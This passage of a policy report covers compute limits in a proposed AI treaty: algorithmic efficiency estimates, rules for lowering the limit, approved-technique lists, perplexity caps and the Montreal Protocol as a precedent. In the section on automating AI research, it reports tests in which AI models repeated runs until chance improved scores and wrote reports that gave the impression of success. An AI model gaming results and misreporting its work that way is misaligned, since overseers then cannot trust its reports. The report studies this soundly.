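| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9 | 3–40 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) | 2–200, a judgement for the following year |
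| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | Rests on a long extrapolation |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Pre-training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65, one standard deviation |
| Epoch AI | Judgement covering all training | 10 | 2–50 |

### What scale means for a low limit

Most of the high estimates come from periods when training runs were growing. If a method saves a larger share of compute in larger runs, its measured benefit rises every year during such a period, even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth in training runs at about 4.1-fold a year for notable models. They estimate that switching to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels. If a treaty had frozen compute at 2017 levels, that additional saving would not have appeared.

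Davidson, again using invented numbers, describes how AI companies probably measure their yearly efficiency gain. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a gain of about 3.3. But the 2026 run was three times larger than the 2025 run, and the new methods may have benefited from the extra size. If the company tried the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5. A treaty holds compute constant, so its members need to know the gain at constant compute, measured near 10²⁴ FLOP.

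Nobody has published that comparison. The low figures from small experiments are not a sound substitute, because 10²⁴ FLOP is 100,000 times larger than the largest Dwarkesh Podcast run and well above the level to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. Methods that improve efficiency at 10²² FLOP already work within MIRI's limit, so the limit would block only the gains that appear in larger runs, and outsiders do not know how large those gains are.

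A low limit could also slow the discovery of new methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that helps large models may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test, so researchers without large runs may overlook it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. But they assume that software alone will not produce rapid progress, so their model cannot test whether it would.

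*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which effective compute is C × min(A, C), where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, in suitable units. Once A reaches C, a developer at a fixed compute limit gains nothing from better algorithms. But the paper suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a lasting cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that work in small runs, and past rates of progress would be a poor guide to how many they would find.

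### Other reasons the estimates differ

Ho doubts that better model designs alone can explain a tenfold yearly gain. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold improvement between two models whose designs are not very different. Better training data probably accounts for much of the gain. Developers used to train models on lightly filtered web pages, but now they select, rewrite and generate text for the tasks they care about. Better data may matter less in large training runs. Patel and Han suggest that large models can absorb poor text that would waste a small model's limited capacity.

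Distillation especially raises catch-up estimates. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its larger teacher model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their calculation for this reason, while MIRI's catch-up estimate includes such gains. Under a treaty, nobody could lawfully train a new teacher above the limit, but developers could still distill from large models released before the treaty took effect.

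Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. Companies publish so little about the compute they spend on it that, according to Epoch AI, no estimate in its survey fully captures the gains. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov compared openly released reasoning models whose underlying pre-trained models predicted text equally well. Later models still improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall (range 35% to 75%). About half of recent progress in these models therefore seems to come from outside pre-training, though Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' closed models.

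Some of that gain comes from computation done when the model is used. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though each answer takes much more computation. In a study that counts only training compute, all of this gain appears as improved efficiency. A treaty that counted only training compute would let a developer train within the limit and make up some of the lost capability by running the model for longer.

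Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the test used. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability scores predicted, and worse on one that involved images. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and expect coding or problem-solving tests to give very different numbers. Treaty drafters worry about particular dangers, such as AI helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and efficiency on those tasks could improve faster or slower than any of these averages.

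### What only the companies know

Researchers outside the companies have to guess the training compute of most leading models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and added that outsiders generally overestimate its training compute. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. IT之家 reports that McCandlish made a similar point, saying that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than people expect. These statements favour the higher estimates, because if outsiders have overestimated the compute used for recent models, they have also underestimated the models' efficiency. But an upper bound on the compute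 of most models does not give a yearly rate of improvement, and Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its experience may not be typical.

A good estimate at a treaty's limit would need several kinds of data that companies normally keep secret:

- the compute used in every stage of training, including experiments and the production of synthetic data;
- the results of old and new methods at equal compute, which Davidson has asked companies to publish;
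- the performance of models they have not released.

Public evidence lags behind companies' unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above the strongest released Claude model. OpenAI had published a similar curve two weeks earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures help competitors but judged shared safety measures more urgent. So far, companies disclose such results voluntarily and choose what to show.

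### If a treaty restricted research

A ban on research into better algorithms, as in MIRI's drafts, should lower the rate of efficiency gains, but no country has tried one, so nobody has measured the effect. The evidence on data quality suggests that a ban covering only model designs and training methods could miss most of the gain at small scale, because that gain may come mainly from better data. Even if a ban covered selecting and cleaning text, inspectors would find it hard to tell this work from permitted data work.

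Without a research ban, companies under a cap would continue to improve their algorithms and store up the results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make this argument in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which examines Pachocki's idea of a common limit on how well models predict text. They argue that somebody could then leak or steal the stored methods, or a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. The same would apply to a compute limit, except that developers could use many of the new methods immediately in runs below it. Inspectors who looked only at finished models would miss the methods that help only in larger runs.

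### If AI did more of the research

AI could instead speed up efficiency gains. McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. That would be serious for a treaty, because efficiency would rise faster without any visible purchase of chips.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI models could invent a training method unaided. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and used models that had never seen the paper describing it. Each model had to improve on a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

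OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. It seems to have achieved this by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports gave the impression of success. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still did not fully match its result, which suggests that models have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

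The test covers one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models of a year earlier would have. It is also demanding, since AI can speed up research long before it can replace researchers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes that AI agents make progress where a computer can easily check success but struggle with open-ended questions. Data selection may be one of the areas where success is easy to check. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past improvements in training data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error.

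Faster coding does not speed up AI progress by the same amount. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work at a leading company 1.6 times faster, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and engineering is only part of their work. These figures will quickly go out of date as models improve. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. It has begun to publish such evidence in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its compute. Outside evaluators are to monitor such figures.

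Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined index of AI benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models sped up later, in late 2025, and many people credit AI coding agents. The blogger nostalgebraist disputes this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, arguing that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, since OpenAI's models had accelerated by a similar amount in 2024, before such agents were much use. If that is right, the acceleration was a one-off gain from a new method rather than the start of a self-reinforcing process.

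Treaty members would want to notice the next acceleration early. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues' statistical method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed.

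## How could an efficiency estimate be turned into a new limit?

To stop the most capable permitted model from improving, a treaty body would have to lower the compute limit as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency grows g-fold each year, the gain after t years is gᵗ. The body wants a run at the new limit, L(t), to have the same effective compute (training compute times the efficiency gain) as a run at the original limit, L₀, had at the start:

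L(t) × gᵗ = L₀, and therefore L(t) = L₀ / gᵗ

The table applies this rule to MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, using both MIRI's assumed threefold yearly gain and the sixfold central estimate from Ho and colleagues. It also shows how long 16 H100 chips would take to reach each limit.

| Years | Limit if g = 3 | Time on 16 H100s | Limit if g = 6 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 730 days | 1 × 10²⁴ | 730 days |
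| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 243 days | 1.7 × 10²³ | 122 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |

If the rate changes, the body divides the limit by each year's gain in turn. A threefold gain followed by a sevenfold one would require cutting the limit to 1/21 of its original level.

Efficiency also rises between revisions. If it grew sixfold a year and the body cut the limit once a year, the strongest permitted run would have almost six times the original effective compute just before each cut. Quarterly cuts would keep that rise to about 1.6-fold. The body could also set each limit at the level it expects to need by the next revision.

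The value of g has to apply to runs near the limit. Davidson describes how this rate depends on scale, so a rate taken from the largest models could lead the body to lower the limit too far.

### Where the rule runs out

By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s running at full speed reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 2.8 × 10²² FLOP in about 20 days. At half speed, they take twice as long. MIRI's drafts don't require anyone to declare a cluster of that size. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents so that an illegally large run on undeclared chips would be too slow to be practical. That reasoning holds for most purposes if the run takes two years, but not if it takes 20 days.

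To keep the time at 730 days, the body would therefore have to divide the cluster size of 16 H100s by gᵗ as well. After two years, the largest undeclared cluster would be 1.8 H100-equivalents at the threefold rate and 0.44 at the sixfold rate. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips in these clusters would be worth roughly $56,000 and $14,000. After a third year at the sixfold rate, they would be worth about $2,300, which is within the price range of a powerful home computer.

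Members could accept a shorter time. If they considered 90 days slow enough, the cluster size could be about eight times larger, which would delay the problem by a little over a year at the sixfold rate.

Small clusters are also harder to find. MIRI notes that a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a 10²⁴ FLOP run on 1,000, and concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s even now. If the cluster size fell to a single chip, inspectors would have to track machines in university departments, small firms and some homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong even if it were possible.

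The body would also have to decide whether to lower the 10²² FLOP threshold for reporting and monitoring runs. If it left the threshold unchanged, the main limit would fall below it after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or 2.6 years at the sixfold rate, and the treaty would then ban runs that nobody had to report. If the body cut both thresholds in proportion, monitoring would start at 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP after two years at the sixfold rate. One H100 performs that many operations in just over three days, so a student with a single chip might need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. MIRI set the threshold at 10²² partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

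If efficiency gains continue at these rates, lowering the limit can therefore offset them for a few years at most. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to restrict research into algorithms too.

### Formula, schedule or judgement

A treaty could make the rule automatic by naming a published measure of efficiency and requiring the limit to fall each year by the factor that measure gives. No government could then delay a cut by withholding its vote. But governments and companies would argue over the measure instead, and small technical choices would have large effects. Ho and colleagues' sixfold and ninefold estimates differ only in which models they count, but after two years they give limits of 2.8 × 10²² and 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The same team's test for faster progress produces false alarms, so an automatic rule that relied on it would sometimes cut the limit for no reason.

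A fixed schedule needs no measurements. The treaty might require a threefold cut each year, so companies and inspectors would know every limit in advance. The risk is that a sudden breakthrough could improve efficiency faster than the schedule assumes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the threefold rate.

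Recent data from OpenAI show how quickly a trend can change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the prediction error of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Negotiators extrapolating from the earlier years would have expected far slower progress. The data do not measure g, because larger training runs lower the error too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using a small set of test data.

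Expert judgement could draw on tests that nobody has yet published. The treaty's staff could train a series of models with the methods of the base year and record how well each performs. They could then find how much compute a newer method needs for the same performance. If the old methods need 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²³, efficiency has improved by a factor of 4. A run at the limit costs around a million dollars, so a treaty body could afford several.

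These tests would have to include new methods that staff found during inspections or that researchers outside the treaty had published. MIRI's draft allows monitored runs to use only approved techniques, most of them old, so those runs would show little efficiency gain even if secret research had advanced far.

Expert judgement is slower than a formula, and governments whose companies would lose from a cut could pressure the experts. Combining judgement with a formula would reduce both problems. The limit could fall to a third of its previous level each year unless the body adopted a different rate based on its tests, so it would still fall if the members could not agree.

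### Who must prove what

The default also determines who bears the burden of proof. If the limit stays in place until somebody proves that it has weakened, a government that opposes a cut only has to cast doubt on the data, which is easy when published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.57-fold to 57-fold a year. If the limit falls automatically, that government has to show that efficiency has risen more slowly than the schedule assumes.

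MIRI compares not knowing how much compute is dangerous to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. This supports tightening the limit by default, but not requiring developers to prove that a model is harmless, which tests can rarely do. It would be fairer to ask them to prove its efficiency at a given amount of compute, which is easier to test.

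Wide error ranges make the choice of rate difficult. Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year, and the two ends of his 80% range, produce very different limits:

| Rate the body adopts | Limit after one year | Limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 1 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²² |
| 50 | 2 × 10²² | 4 × 10²⁰ |

To be roughly 90% confident that effective compute had not risen, the body would have to adopt the fiftyfold rate, which would bring the limit close to the monitoring threshold within a year. If the body averages estimates, it should use the geometric mean, because efficiency gains multiply. For rates of 2 and 50, the geometric mean is 10, while the ordinary average is 26.

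A limit that is too low deprives society of useful models, which MIRI accepts could be very valuable. It also extends monitoring to ordinary users and gives members a reason to leave the treaty. The body can raise the limit later, but it may not win back members who have left. A limit that is too high could allow a developer to train a dangerous model, and lowering the limit afterwards would not remove that model. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections.

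This difference in consequences favours a rate somewhat above the central estimate, with frequent revisions so that an error does not compound for years. The right margin also depends on the treaty's aim. MIRI distinguishes between preventing any model better than those that existed before the agreement and preventing only unacceptably dangerous ones. Somebody worried about job losses might want the first aim, which would require the body to respond to every gain that could produce a model better than the earlier ones. The second aim leaves more room for error, but nobody knows how much.

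### A list of approved techniques

A treaty could try to hold g at 1 instead of adjusting the limit to keep up with it. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues does this with an AI Technique Whitelist. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on the list, which the technical body maintains and may change. Developers must give inspectors supervised access to all their training code and data before a run starts. The body also approves in advance any small changes developers may make during the run.

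The draft defines methods broadly to include model designs, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters, the selection and generation of data, and reinforcement learning. The definition excludes anything that leaves the parameters unchanged, such as prompting. A developer could therefore still get better results from an approved model by finding better ways to use it.

If the list worked perfectly, monitored runs would gain nothing from new methods and the main limit could stay at 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI describes the remaining risk as two gambles. The first is that nobody can build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods that existed before the agreement. The second is that nobody can do so with 10²² FLOP and methods from illegal research. Inspectors do not check runs that small, and if secret research eventually raised efficiency a hundredfold, a run of 10²² FLOP would match one at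 the original limit.

The body would also need to revise the list of approved techniques. Researchers might ask it to approve a technique that makes models safer but also reduces the compute needed to train them. The body could approve the technique and cut the limit by the same factor, halving the limit if the technique halved the compute needed. It would have to test the technique together with everything already on the list, because experiments by Gundlach and colleagues showed that the combined saving from several techniques often differs from the product of their separate savings.

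A list is most useful if the body applies it alongside a falling limit. The list slows the growth of g, and if inspectors find a method that is not on it, they have evidence that somebody has done banned research. The list offers little protection against a different approach to AI that needs far less compute, which Scher and colleagues consider possible.

### Limiting perplexity instead

Pachocki's proposal would limit pre-training loss instead of compute. Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.7, or about 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Because better methods lower the loss, a limit on loss would need no correction for efficiency gains in pre-training.

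OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but under five months at the pace since February 2026.

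*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal. Developers would agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. They would then set the next limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up. This puts the burden of proof on developers who want to go further. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue.

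The figures for OpenAI's models in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, illustrate his objection that loss leaves out reinforcement learning:

| Model | Loss after pre-training | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. If Ivanov's estimate for open models holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

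Kaplan also objects that developers can change the number through how they set up training or format the test, and that the shift to reinforcement learning under a cap could be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could spend the time under a cap looking for better ways to train. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

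Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. Members could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and using one shared set of test data.

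Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as part of a wider set of rules, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

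In a treaty, perplexity would work better as evidence for revising a compute limit than as a replacement for the limit. Inspectors could measure the loss that monitored runs reach with a known amount of compute. If a newer method reached the same loss with a third of the compute, pre-training would be three times as efficient. The body would still need capability tests to account for reinforcement learning.

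### Does a compute limit reward efficiency research?

A company that is not allowed to use more compute can improve its models only through better methods, so a limit could speed up research that makes the limit less effective. The size of this effect is unclear. Companies already have a strong reason to save compute because it is expensive, and a limit also prevents the large experiments that reveal some new methods.

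The revision rule discourages companies from publishing methods that improve efficiency. If a company publishes a method that triples efficiency, the body cuts the limit to a third for everyone and the company gains no lasting advantage. The company can train a better model under the existing limit if it keeps the method secret. The body's estimate of g will therefore be too low unless inspectors can see unpublished work.

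One response is to restrict the research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by about a year. Such a cap would slow the growth of g and make revisions less urgent, but companies could switch the compute back as soon as the cap ended, and Larsen and colleagues expect capabilities to jump if they did.

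## How did the Montreal Protocol tighten its limits without new ratifications?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties have lowered those limits several times through adjustments, which bind every party without new ratifications. The protocol is probably the best existing model for a compute limit that has to fall over time.

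The treaty first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, solvents and foams, and halons, which put out fires. A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports. To compare chemicals, each government multiplies each one's tonnage by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage per tonne relative to CFC-11. The original text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988), gives CFC-113 a value of 0.8 and halon-1301 a value of 10. A country that consumed 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 would report 140 weighted tonnes.

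### Article 2(9) step by step

The power to adjust is in Article 2(9). The current version appears in *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a consolidated text that includes changes up to 2018. The procedure works as follows:

1. Under Article 6, expert panels review the scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence, and the parties use their reports to assess the limits at least every four years.
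2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they may vote as a last resort.
5. The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies all parties of the decision, which takes effect six months later unless the parties chose another date.

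An adjustment binds all parties, including any that voted against it or missed the vote. Article 2(9) contains no opt-out, and Article 18 bans reservations. A government that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty, which requires a year's notice.

The parties adopted a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995. According to the depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), notification followed on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August, eight months after adoption. Adjustments adopted in 1992 took about ten months to take effect, and those adopted in 2018 took about seven and a half.

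Including the six months' advance circulation, a proposal therefore takes more than a year to become binding. In 14 months, algorithmic efficiency would rise 3.6-fold at MIRI's rate of threefold per year, and about eightfold at a rate of sixfold per year. A compute treaty that copied Article 2(9) would need shorter periods. It could also copy the ozone parties' practice of adopting several years of future cuts in one decision, so that most cuts would not require repeating the procedure.

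### From consumption shares to two majorities

Under the original voting rule, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. If 50 of 60 voting parties were in favour but the ten opponents accounted for 55% of consumption, the proposal would fail. A large consumer that stayed away also counted against it, because the rule measured support against the consumption of all parties.

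The 1987 text required a larger coalition to cancel the 50% cut in CFCs scheduled for 1998 than to deepen it. The cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

The parties replaced the consumption test in 1990. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* contains the new rule, which still requires two-thirds of the parties voting but adds separate majorities among the "Article 5 parties" and among all other parties. Article 5 parties are developing countries whose consumption was below 0.3 kilograms per person, and they received ten extra years to comply.

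If 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing countries, an adjustment needs at least 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the other 40. A proposal backed by all 110 developing countries and 20 others would fail despite having 130 votes. Poorer countries, which consumed little of the controlled substances, gained a collective veto they had lacked under the old rule, and industrialised countries kept theirs. Because of the two-thirds requirement, a bare majority in each group is not enough.

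The parties needed a formal amendment, not an adjustment, to change the voting rule itself. They adopted the amendment and the cuts at the same London meeting, but the amendment entered into force in 1992, more than a year after the cuts.

### How the CFC limit fell to zero

The 1987 text froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then required cuts to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The parties replaced this schedule twice. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the first replacement, adopted in London, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992) contains the second. The table shows the limits for countries without the ten-year delay, as a percentage of their 1986 consumption.

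| Year | 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Under the original schedule, a developed country could have consumed a total of 4.85 times its 1986 amount of CFCs between 1994 and 2000. The London schedule reduced this to 2.45 times and the Copenhagen schedule to 0.5 times, apart from uses that the parties agreed were essential. So within five years of signing a treaty to halve CFC consumption, governments had committed to ending it. The legislatures that ratified the original text did not have to ratify either change.

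In London, the parties also used the power to rearrange the whole schedule. They removed the 20% cut due in July 1993, so for 18 months the permitted level would be higher than under the original text. They later closed most of that gap at Copenhagen.

New evidence helped bring about the second acceleration. The parties had already agreed in London to review the schedule in 1992, aiming to speed it up. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* attributes the earlier deadline to reports that ozone loss was accelerating. Companies had 13 months between the Copenhagen meeting and the 75% cut, although the adjustment became legally binding only in September 1993.

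In 1995, the parties confirmed that the ten-year delay for developing countries ran from the London schedule, not the faster Copenhagen one, so these countries had until 2010 to stop consuming CFCs. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*, all parties had phased out CFCs by then.

The parties could revisit a decision soon after making it, as they did with the pesticide methyl bromide. In 1995 they agreed that industrialised countries would phase it out by 2010. Two years later they brought the date forward to 2005 and lowered the limit for 2001 from 75% to 50% of 1991 consumption, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997). They kept an exemption for critical uses, which later led to litigation in the United States.

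### Seven rounds of adjustments and no vote

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists 14 texts, which the parties adopted at seven meetings in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. Several meetings produced separate texts for different groups of chemicals. The 2007 adjustments accelerated developing countries' phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to the ozone layer. The deadline moved from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance until 2040 for servicing old equipment.

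The parties have never used the voting rule. They came close to their first vote on any subject in 2026, when Russia and Czechia both sought a seat on the committee that reviews compliance. In July, the Ozone Secretariat's *OEWG48* (2026) reported that the parties had agreed on Azerbaijan instead, avoiding a vote that would have been unprecedented in the treaty's history. *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that covers environmental talks, also notes that a vote would have been the first.

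The possibility of a vote may still have helped, since a government that expects to lose has a reason to compromise, but it is impossible to tell from the record how much. No party has had to carry out a cut it voted against, so there is also no evidence of what happens when a major power has to do so. A compute treaty might face that situation early if the United States or China opposed a lower limit.

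### Where the power ends

An adjustment can change the limits on chemicals already in the treaty's annexes. To control a new chemical, the parties have to adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 1987 text was less clear about this, because one sentence in Article 2(10) could be read to mean that a decision to add a chemical would take effect after a two-thirds vote. The London Amendment deleted that sentence.

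The parties used both procedures at their September 1997 meeting. The adjustments took effect automatically in June 1998. The amendment, which introduced licences for imports and exports, needed 20 ratifications and entered into force in 1999. After that, it bound each further country only once that country had ratified it. The first four amendments were not universally ratified until 2014, 24 years after the parties adopted the oldest.

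An adjustment binds only countries that have accepted the controls it changes. The London Amendment added carbon tetrachloride to the list of controlled substances, and in 1992 the parties brought its phase-out forward by adjustment. The new date did not bind countries that had not ratified the London Amendment.

The latest amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry adopted to replace HCFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties discussed them for six years before agreeing in 2015 to work towards an amendment. They adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. By November 2026, ten years after its adoption, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, leaving 22 outside it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

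Now that HFCs are in an annex, the parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)* also lets the parties adjust the global warming potentials used to compare these gases. Nitrous oxide is still not in any annex, so controlling it would take another amendment. Lesotho called it the last ozone-depleting substance that the Protocol does not control and asked for a technical study in July 2026, but withdrew the request.

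Lowering a compute treaty's limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP is like making a deeper cut in CFCs, while extending the treaty from training models to running them is like adding HFCs. Equipment lists are harder to classify. If each new chip counted as a new substance, the treaty would need a ratified amendment for every generation of hardware. Drafters could avoid this by defining chips by their performance, so that the treaty covered new ones automatically.

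Article 2(9) also lets the parties revise ozone-depleting potentials, which offers a precedent for revising the rates that convert chips into H100-equivalents. In 1995 the parties lowered the figure for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Would the same conditions hold for compute?

Several features of the ozone problem made it easier for governments to accept changes they could not individually refuse. Nobody can measure how much each feature contributed, but most apply less strongly to training compute.

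**Measurable quantities.** Governments report their production, imports and exports every year, and scientists can check the reports against measurements of the atmosphere. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes how these checks revealed unreported emissions of CFC-11 between 2013 and 2019. Measurements for 2023 also show 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes of unexplained emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing. The treaty's scientific panel traced 30 to 50% of these unexplained emissions to eastern China. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the gap between reported and measured emissions was still there in November 2026.

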